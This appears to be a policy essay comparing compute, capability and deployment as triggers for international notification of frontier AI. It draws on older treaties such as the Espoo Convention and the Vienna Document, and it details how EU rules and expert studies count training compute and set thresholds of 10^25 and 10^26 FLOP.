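# Choosing the trigger for international notification of frontier AI: compute, capability or deployment

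## What a notification trigger does, and how older treaties define theirs

International notification means that one state tells others about an activity that could affect them, usually before the activity begins. Governments already do this for missile tests, large military exercises and power stations near a border. Researchers have recently proposed international agreements on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They argue that harm from such a model, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon it helped someone build, would not stay inside the country that built the model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found that most would apply to models above a set amount of training computation. Many go beyond notification to include audits or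 a power to halt development. States might accept a duty only to notify sooner, because it is less demanding.

Even a duty this small needs a notification trigger, which is the fact or event that obliges a state to inform the others. A promise to report "dangerous AI work" would be too vague, because each government would decide for itself what was dangerous, and nobody could later show that a silent government had broken its promise. The three main candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model, the result of a test of what the model can do, and the decision to release or use it. Most triggers operating today are domestic. They require a company to inform its own government or, in the EU, the European Commission, but give other states no right to be told.

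### Telling, consulting and asking consent

Notification is a lighter duty than consultation or consent. A state that only has to notify another shares information and can then act as it chooses. A state that has to consult must also talk to the other state and seek in good faith an arrangement both can accept, but it still makes the final decision. If a treaty requires consent, the other state can refuse. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, for instance, a country may not ship hazardous waste abroad until the receiving country has agreed in writing.

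The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts rules of international law, included both notice and consultation in its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. Article 8 covers notice, and Article 9 then lets any of the states concerned call for consultations. If these fail, the state where the activity takes place may still authorise it, provided it takes the other states' interests into account. The Commission states explicitly in its 2001 commentary that the affected states have no veto.

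After giving notice under Article 8, the state of origin must wait up to six months for the notified states to reply before it makes its decision. A six-month delay would matter much more to an AI company than filling out a form, so any proposal for AI notification has to specify whether it includes a waiting period. The receiving governments could use the time to repair vulnerable software, warn laboratories or ask questions. Their lead time is the interval between a notification and the first moment the model could cause harm outside its developer.

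### The life of a model

A developer first plans the size of the training run, reserves the chips and estimates the cost. In pre-training, usually the largest stage, the model learns from very large amounts of data. The developer then trains it further in post-training, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. In evaluation, the developer or an outside body tests what the model can do. Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Release gives outsiders access to the model, either through an online service, which the company can later withdraw, or by publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which is irreversible.

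In practice, developers test unfinished models, use them internally while post-training continues, and keep training them after release. A treaty that required notification at "the end of training" would therefore leave it unclear when the duty applied.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in a training run, not the speed at which they are done. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, above which a model counts as carrying "systemic risk". A single chip doing 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips, running perfectly, would take just under twelve days. Most thresholds proposed for agreements between states are lower, and Scholefield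 and colleagues found figures from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

### Size as the trigger: megawatts and troops

States drew up the Espoo Convention in 1991 for projects whose pollution crosses a border. The amended text, published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) as *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), requires a state planning a project to notify its neighbours if the project is listed in Appendix I and is "likely to cause a significant adverse transboundary impact". The state must notify them as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public.

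Many entries on the list set a numerical threshold. A thermal power station counts if it has a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, an airport if its basic runway is at least 2,100 metres long, and a pig farm if it has more than 900 places for sows. An engineer can check these thresholds against the drawings. Other entries have no number, such as "large dams and reservoirs" or "deforestation of large areas". Governments can disagree about these, and about the word "significant" in the other half of the test, and the drafters evidently expected them to. A neighbour that has not been notified of a listed project but thinks it should have been can demand information. If the two sides still disagree, either can take the question to a commission of three experts, who normally report within two months.

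The Vienna Document also uses a countable trigger, the number of troops or weapons in a military exercise. It is a set of military confidence-building measures among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) lists the thresholds as 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles, or 250 heavy artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers. A state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise that will reach any one of these at any time, and at 13,000 troops it must also invite observers. The Document is politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to follow it but it is not a treaty.

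The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the forerunner of the Vienna Document, set the threshold at more than 25,000 troops, with 21 days' notice. By 2012, some thought even 9,000 was too high. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes a resolution calling for lower thresholds to reflect modern warfare. Four months later, governments adopted a different measure instead. Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12* (2012), a state that has held no notifiable exercise in a calendar year gives notice of one smaller exercise of its choice. Governments probably would not have needed this rule if the thresholds had still covered the exercises that mattered.

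States have not managed the regular five-yearly update of the Vienna Document since 2016. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) attributes this to Russia, which rejected a package of changes in 2019 and stopped implementing the Document altogether in March 2022. The Arms Control Association gives a less one-sided history, in which Russia proposed modernising the Document before 2014 and the United States and its allies showed no interest.

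Like megawatts of heat output or numbers of tanks, training compute is a single number that a planner knows in advance and that serves as a proxy for what people fear. But a given amount of training compute yields more capability as methods improve, whereas a given heat output continues to correspond to roughly the same amount of fuel burnt. Inspectors also cannot count operations by looking at a data centre, the way they can count tanks in a field.

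The Espoo duty also applies only to projects that need a decision from a national authority, so it would not cover a training run that needs no permit. A state might therefore have to notify its neighbours of a gas-fired plant that powers a data centre, but not of the model inside. The UNECE text also excludes impacts "exclusively of a global nature". It was written for cases such as a factory whose pollution drifts into a nearby country, whereas a model that anyone can reach online does not affect neighbouring countries in particular.

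### Assessed risk as the trigger

The International Law Commission's articles do not list the activities that require notification. Under Article 8, the duty begins when an assessment indicates "a risk of causing significant transboundary harm". The state of origin must then give states likely to be affected "timely notification of the risk and the assessment", along with the technical information on which the assessment is based. The definition of risk includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The low-probability case fits frontier AI fairly well, since many of the outcomes people worry about are unlikely and very bad.

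The Commission had considered a list of activities and decided against it. According to the United Nations commentary, a list would be incomplete, fast-moving technology would soon date it, and the danger of most activities depends on how and where they are carried out. Without a list, the trigger depends on the word "significant", which the Commission concedes is ambiguous. It means more than detectable but not necessarily serious, and states have to decide case by case what qualifies. Article 14 also lets a state withhold data vital to its national security or to industrial secrets. For a frontier model, that exception could cover most of what other governments would want to know.

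The articles also did not become a treaty, and they remain a statement of what lawyers thought the rule was or ought to be. The UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) records that the Commission recommended a convention based on its draft. Pemmaraju, who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the Assembly "took note" of the text.

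A capability threshold works on the same principle. It is a stated level of ability, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, at which a duty begins, and an evaluation takes the place of the Commission's risk assessment. The articles assume that assessment comes first, then notification, then the decision whether to authorise. That order suits a dam, which an engineer can assess on paper before construction starts. But a full evaluation needs a trained model, so by the time the result is in, the training run is over and the developer's staff may already be using the model.

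A harder legal mismatch is that the articles cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", which the Commission meant narrowly. The harm has to follow from the nature of the activity, not from a later policy decision. In the United Nations commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the risk that the stockpile will explode counts, but the risk that a government will one day fire the weapons does not. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen looks more like the fired weapons. A model that escapes its developer's control and disables hospital computers abroad is closer to the explosion, though a lawyer could still dispute whether the consequence is physical. A state that relied on the 2001 articles to demand notice of a frontier model would first have to argue that they cover the harm it feared.

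### A planned event as the trigger

The simplest trigger is in an agreement on intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988. Under the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, published by the U.S. Department of State, each side must notify the other of "any launch of a strategic ballistic missile" at least 24 hours in advance, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The notice is valid for four days, so a short postponement doesn't require a new one, and neither does a cancellation.

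The two governments took seventeen years to agree to give notice of "any" launch. Their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents covered only launches that went beyond a state's own territory in the direction of the other party. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required a navy to announce a danger zone but not to say what the danger was. The SALT II treaty, which never took effect, would have excluded submarine launches and single launches that stayed within national territory. Each of these limits left a class of launches that the other side was not told about, and the 1988 text has none of them.

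*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow still operate it. More ambitious schemes between the two governments, including a joint data exchange centre and a more intrusive system of notices before and after launch, failed in disputes over missile defence and trust. The paper concludes that modest and clearly defined agreements endure. That fits its cases, but missile launches are unusually easy to agree about, because each side's satellites and radars will detect them anyway and both sides badly want to prevent a test from being mistaken for an attack. Russia stopped participating in the Vienna Document even though it also had clear numerical thresholds.

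The decision to release or use a model is the closest AI equivalent of a missile launch. But a missile launches at a single moment, while a model may go first to the company's engineers, then to a few customers and then to the public, so a treaty would have to specify which of these steps triggers notification. Everyone can see a public release, so advance notice of it adds little besides lead time. Internal deployment is hard to see from outside, and a notification might be the only way another state would learn of it. Published weights also stay in circulation, whereas a test flight is over within the hour.

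A government also knows when it is about to fire its own missiles. But private companies build most frontier models, and a government can pass on only what they have told it. An international trigger therefore depends on a domestic reporting rule in every participating state.

### What states owe one another at present

Neither of two documents from the autumn of 2026 obliges a state to notify others of a training run or a release, though they might look like the start of an international duty.

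President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms more bluntly as companies policing themselves. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. No other government is a party, and even a binding version would be American law, which would not by itself oblige the United States to notify other governments.

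The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, comes closer because states signed it. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain did so, along with ten companies, but the United States and China did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports promises of outside testing and shutdown mechanisms, and Macron spoke of better sharing of alerts when a serious incident occurs. The signatories set no common risk limits. An incident alert also differs from a notification trigger because it begins only after something has gone wrong.

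An understanding between the United States and China would matter more than either document, but their record on missiles suggests it would be hard to reach. China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009. Alberque and colleagues write that China, citing operational security and the risk of intelligence gathering, has resisted a formal agreement with the United States. Still, it voluntarily notified the United States and other countries before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024.

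General international law also provides a limited basis for notification. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity". The United Nations commentary cites the case as a source of the duty to notify. One could extend that duty to a government that knows a model on its territory is about to do serious damage abroad, but it would be much harder to extend it to routine notice of training runs.

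### Five tests for a trigger

The older agreements suggest five questions to put to compute, capability and deployment.

A trigger should be measurable, so that two governments with the same facts reach the same answer. A heat output of 300 megawatts meets this test, but "large dams" does not. "Significant" harm meets it only if a panel of experts can be called on to decide disputed cases.

How early a trigger needs to fire depends on what the recipients have to do. Twenty-four hours is enough to tell a radar crew that a missile launch is only a test, but it would be of little use to a government that had to get its hospitals and power companies to repair their software. The Vienna Document's 42 days and the Commission's six months leave time for questions, but a trigger can give that much notice only if it is based on something people know well beforehand.

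Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. A general staff that wants no observers can plan for 12,900 troops, or call one large exercise two smaller ones, and a developer might treat a training run in the same way. A trigger that relies on an assessment can be gamed differently. The Commission expected that operators would normally carry out the assessment themselves, under guidelines from the state, so the party with the most to lose from a finding of serious risk would also write the assessment.

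A numerical trigger can lose its meaning over time, as shown by the fall from 25,000 troops to 9,000, and then to one exercise of a state's own choosing. Somebody has to be able to change the number, and in the OSCE, where decisions need consensus, a single government can block the change. A trigger based on risk keeps its meaning better. The Commission's United Nations commentary gives the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. The duties would apply from then on without anyone amending the text.

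Treaties also differ in how far other states can check whether a trigger has been met. Under the Vienna Document, a state accepts up to three inspections a year on its territory, which gives others some chance of finding an unannounced exercise. States can also demand an explanation of unusual military activity. The Arms Control Association notes that several tried this over the Russian build-up near Ukraine in April 2021 and again that December. Russia invaded two months later. Both procedures need the cooperation of the state under suspicion. The 1988 missile agreement works without inspectors because a launch is visible from a great distance. Other states can also see the public release of an AI model, but not a training run, an evaluation result or a model's use inside the company that made it.

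## Compute as the trigger: how training computation is counted

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models a government should look at first. They were writing about domestic rules in the United States and the EU, but most of their reasons would also hold for notification between countries.

The main advantage of a compute trigger is timing. A developer can estimate a run's compute while still planning it, before there is a finished model to test. The estimate is also easy to make, because it needs only a few numbers that the developer already has. Outsiders can check it to some degree, since a cloud company that rents out chips can see how heavily a customer uses them without learning how the model works. The duty to notify also falls mainly on the richest developers, who can best afford it.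 *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites an estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million.

Compute is useful as a trigger only if it is related to the risks people fear. Heim and Koessler base that link on scaling laws, the statistical regularity that models trained with more compute get better at predicting text, and usually at other tasks too. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as a first filter to bring models to a regulator's attention, and use later tests to decide what safeguards each model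 needs. A treaty that only required notification would use compute only as that first filter. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, similarly accepts compute as a stand-in until direct measures of capability mature.

### Counting by parameters

The first method starts from the model's design. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, or four more operations. That makes six:

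training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying 32 billion by 15.5 trillion gives 4.96 × 10^23, and six times that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all trillion parameters by mistake would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times as much and well over the threshold.

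The European Commission gives the formula with the total number of parameters, but only for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Erben and colleagues state explicitly that only active parameters count, and a treaty would need to do the same.

The simple formula leaves out some computation, mainly for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others around it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Meta trained that model mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The simple formula would undercount by more for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

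### Counting by hardware

A developer can instead count what the chips did:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maximum in the manufacturer's specification. Chips never sustain it, because they often have to wait for data to arrive or for another calculation to finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Erben and colleagues report that it is typically 20% to 60% for language models.

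A developer might train a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, which is close to the figure for Nvidia's H100. (xAI's cluster in Memphis was the first to reach that number of H100s, in July 2024.) Together the chips could do 10^20 operations per second, and at 40% utilisation they do 4 × 10^19. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

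The estimate depends on accurate inputs. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but had to guess the utilisation, could put this same run anywhere from 1.6 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The number format also matters, because chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Using the peak speed for the wrong format throws the estimate off by a factor of about two. The European Commission, the JRC study and the Forum all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues justify this by noting that, for the same number of operations, precision makes little difference to the model's capability.

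### How far the two counts disagree

The parameter formula covers only the operations that the model's design requires, but the chips may perform others. For example, developers often save memory by having the chips calculate some intermediate results twice. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude this recomputation because it adds nothing to the model's abilities, but a record of chip usage will include it. If the same chips were also running another job, their logs may not separate it from the training run.

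Close agreement between the parameter and hardware estimates can also mislead. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by the operations per token from the parameter formula, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. Putting that figure into the hardware formula returns the parameter estimate. The hardware estimate is an independent check only if someone has measured utilisation on the chips themselves.

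Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and compare the geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. This mean would typically be within about 18% of both figures. An annex to the study refers instead to the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. More importantly, averaging helps only when the errors are random. If the hardware count is higher because it includes work that the rules exclude, the average will also be too high.

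The European Commission lets developers use any method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The choice of method can shift the figure by more than that. Even within the permitted error, a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about such details, because the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals between two and three months of growth. This reasoning is fair if the aim is to catch frontier models in general, but it would help less in a dispute over one model just under the threshold, where a government accused of failing to notify could point to the margin of error. A treaty could address this by requiring notification whenever the upper end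 of the estimate reaches the threshold.

### What belongs in the count

Both methods require deciding which computation counts as training. The EU's AI Act uses the term cumulative compute, and its recitals extend this to all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission's guidelines give more detail. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to developers to 24 August.

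Heim and Koessler had advised against the broad definition. They wanted to count only pre-training compute because scaling laws describe it, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model), and developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

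A year later Heim co-wrote the JRC study, which counts post-training. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, to improve the model's reasoning. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. They also acknowledge relying partly on informal conversations with AI companies' employees because so few companies publish how they divide their compute, a difficulty that anyone drafting a treaty would share.

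Of the three sets of rules, only the first has official standing. The JRC study is outside advice, which the European Commission did not always follow, and the Forum represents the companies that would count the compute.

| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data are public | Left out if other models could reuse the data | No rule |
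| Distillation | Teacher's training left out | Teacher's training left out, its work during the student's training counts | No rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule appears to cover it | Counts, including the model's own attempts | No rule |
| Merged models | Adds up the compute behind all the weights | Counts a shared base once; in some cases counts only the largest part | Counts all parts if the developer trains them further together |
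| Abandoned experiments | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Tolerance | 30% error | Up to 20% of the total can go without detailed tracking | Simplifications worth under 5% |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the European Commission counts the computation for all 100. Erben and colleagues would count none of it. They argue that synthetic data resembles a dataset written by people because the developer can store it, sell it or train a different model on it. They add that an auditor often cannot tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or how many samples were discarded. Their rule would be easier to apply, particularly for a company that buys its data and doesn't know what went into producing it, but they acknowledge that it departs from the wording of the Act.

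In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger model (the teacher). The student can be much more capable than its own training compute would suggest because it benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting the teacher's training compute, and describes the European Commission's draft guidelines as doing so. The final guidelines leave it out, even when the teacher is an earlier form of the same model. This is probably the biggest gap in the EU count. Closing it would be awkward, though, because one teacher may have dozens of students, and each student's count would include all of the teacher's training compute.

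In reinforcement learning, the count can depend heavily on whether it includes the model's attempts at a task, which can take far more computation than the adjustments that follow from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. Each move it generated in practice games against itself took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the adjustments would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The choice of what to count hardly matters in other cases, such as Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built on Llama. A later round of training on preferred answers used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original Llama model.

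Merging models raises the problem of double counting. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture of experts. The European Commission's rule adds these up to 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest model, at 10^25, because combining models does not add up their abilities. They recognise that a developer could use this rule to hide computation, and would revisit it if anyone did. The Forum would count all ten if the developer then trained them together, but not if they remained separate models that a program switches between.

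### When another firm continues the training

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can train it further. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of pre-training as work on the same model, even after release, so any further training adds to the model's compute total. A different firm becomes responsible for the modified model only if its changes are significant, which as a guide means that its own training used more than a third of the original model's compute. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the original counts as a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

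A firm that trained Kimi K2 further would reach the one-third limit at about 10^24 FLOP of added compute. It would then have the ordinary duties of a developer, but the combined total of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP would still be well below the level that requires notification. If the original is already a systemic-risk model, a firm that passes the one-third limit must itself notify the European Commission.

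The limit is a fraction because teaching a larger model the same thing takes more compute, so a fixed number would be more lenient on firms that modify small models. But a third of the original compute is a lot, and the European Commission says that few modifications may currently reach it. Much smaller modifications can matter. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training with about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%. This result covers one narrow skill and is little evidence about dangerous ones, but it suggests that the compute used in a modification is a poor guide to its effect.

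The rule also appears to leave a gap when two firms train a model in turn. The first could stop short of 10^25 FLOP and the second could add less than a third more compute, taking the model past the threshold without either having to notify anyone. In the EU, both firms would at least answer to the same authority. Under an international agreement, they might be in different countries, with each government knowing about only part of the training. The agreement would have to say which government gives notice and how that government learns about training done before the model reached its territory.

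### Staying under the line

Heim and Koessler count resistance to gaming among compute's strengths, since a developer that trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model. But a developer can lower its declared figure without weakening the model if it does the same amount of computation and arranges for some of it to fall into a category the rules leave out, or splits it among models or firms whose totals nobody adds together. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute creates an incentive to design training around it.

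The strength of the incentive depends on what a developer avoids by staying below the threshold. In the EU, a developer that crosses it must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A treaty that required only notification would give companies less to avoid. But governments might have a stronger motive than companies. A state that wanted to hide its developers' progress from rivals could interpret every ambiguous rule in the developers' favour, and under most arrangements it would do the counting itself.

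The best protection is to count all compute by default and make a developer justify each exception. The European Commission and Erben and colleagues both start from this principle but allow different exceptions. It also helps to keep counting for the whole life of the model. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that expects to stay below the threshold must still monitor its compute and give notice if later training takes the model over, so it gains nothing by postponing training until after release. Adding up the compute behind merged models removes the advantage of building a large model in pieces.

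Reporting by both methods makes it harder to leave work out, because the chips' total includes computation of every kind and so sets a rough ceiling. A parameter count far below that ceiling needs explaining. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators, partly because it reveals less about a model's design, which might also appeal to states. But chip records do not show which technique the computation was used for, so each exception requires the developer to disclose more about how it trained the model. This is a strong reason to keep exceptions few in an agreement between rivals.

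A strict rule that counts compute broadly may discourage model merging, a useful technique that can double the total while adding little capability. But developers can exploit allowances meant to reduce paperwork. Erben and colleagues would exempt up to 20% of the compute from detailed tracking, but would let the regulator demand details of any technique that worried it. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to report only the best variant of each underlying model in a given period, such as six months, and would let them judge which is best.

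The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold, so developers gain less by staying just under it. States that agreed on a compute trigger would have no such authority above them unless they created one. Alternatively, they could give each other the right to ask about a model that seemed too capable for its declared compute.

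## 10^25 or 10^26: where the compute line is drawn and how many models it catches

Once countries agree on how to count training compute, they need a number at which the duty to notify begins. EU law uses 10^25 FLOP. The United States government chose 10^26 in 2023, and some American states still use it.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run at each threshold. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and rented at $2 an hour. After adding 50% for bugs and failed runs, he arrived at about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. Many companies had spent more than $10 million on a single run, but very few had spent $100 million. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than its legislators expected.

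### Where 10^25 comes from

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Tests or a decision by the European Commission can establish that a model has them. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, though the developer can argue otherwise.

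Erben and colleagues think legislators probably chose the 10^25 threshold to catch models as capable as the best ones available during drafting. The EU's institutions reached their final agreement in December 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best-known of these. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, evaluate models before release and restrict access to them.

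The European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 and shows no amendment from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act. The Commission could change the number without reopening the Act by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In July 2025 it was planning to brief those governments on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Nine months later it still had not committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission's scientific advisers met in November 2026 to plan their first work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists subjects such as cyber risk and loss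 of control, but not the compute threshold.

### 10^26 in American rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. This was a purely domestic notification trigger. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Such a model might help someone design a pathogen even if it was trained with a thousandth of the compute used for a leading chatbot.

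The EU's figure was below the compute of the leading models of 2023, whereas the American one was above it and would catch only the next generation. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, ending the federal duty before any publicly known model had crossed its main threshold of 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first published model above that level was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

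The Biden administration had used 10^26 again in its last days, in an export-control rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, but the Trump administration dropped that too. The threshold is still used in state laws such as California's SB 53, where it helps decide which developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

### A draft treaty with thresholds at 10^22 and 10^24

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, have proposed much lower thresholds for an agreement between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the If Anyone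 Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders, uses the same thresholds and sets out the duties in detail.

Each state would have to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, whether by its own agencies or by anyone else in its territory. A state that discovered a forbidden run would have to halt it and report it to a new international agency, the ISIA. The run could resume only with the agency's approval.

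The state would have to report each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the agency before the run began. The report would include all the training code and an estimate of the total compute, and the agency's staff would get supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run would count as approved. But the agency could extend this period as often as it liked, and a state that thought the delay excessive could only appeal. The agency could also ask for copies of the model during training, and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

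Anyone could train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the agency. The agency could also make exceptions above that threshold, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, if two thirds of its Executive Council agreed.

Although this is one of the most concrete texts written for states, it would not make them notify one another. The agency would keep declared runs confidential and tell other governments about one only if it found a violation. A government could infer only that the agency had not objected to its rival's lawful declarations. The middle tier is closer to the consent rule for hazardous waste than to notice of a missile launch.

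Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a threshold that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They point out that some models close to the frontier in 2025 used only slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. As training methods improve, future models trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable than these. Scher and colleagues concede that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

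These are reasons for a ban, and they apply poorly to a requirement only to notify. Clark estimates that 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000, which a university research group could afford. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and considered fewer than half of them notable. A government notified of every run above 10^22 FLOP would spend most of its time on models that nobody was worried about.

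### Counting the models above each threshold

Epoch AI's itemised list, from about mid-2025, has 33 published models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It names another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

Many of these estimates are rough. When a developer has published too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models whose compute was known, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For most of the models, the list would therefore be weak evidence that a government had failed to notify.

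The most detailed forecast is Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with weights they acknowledge are subjective. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.

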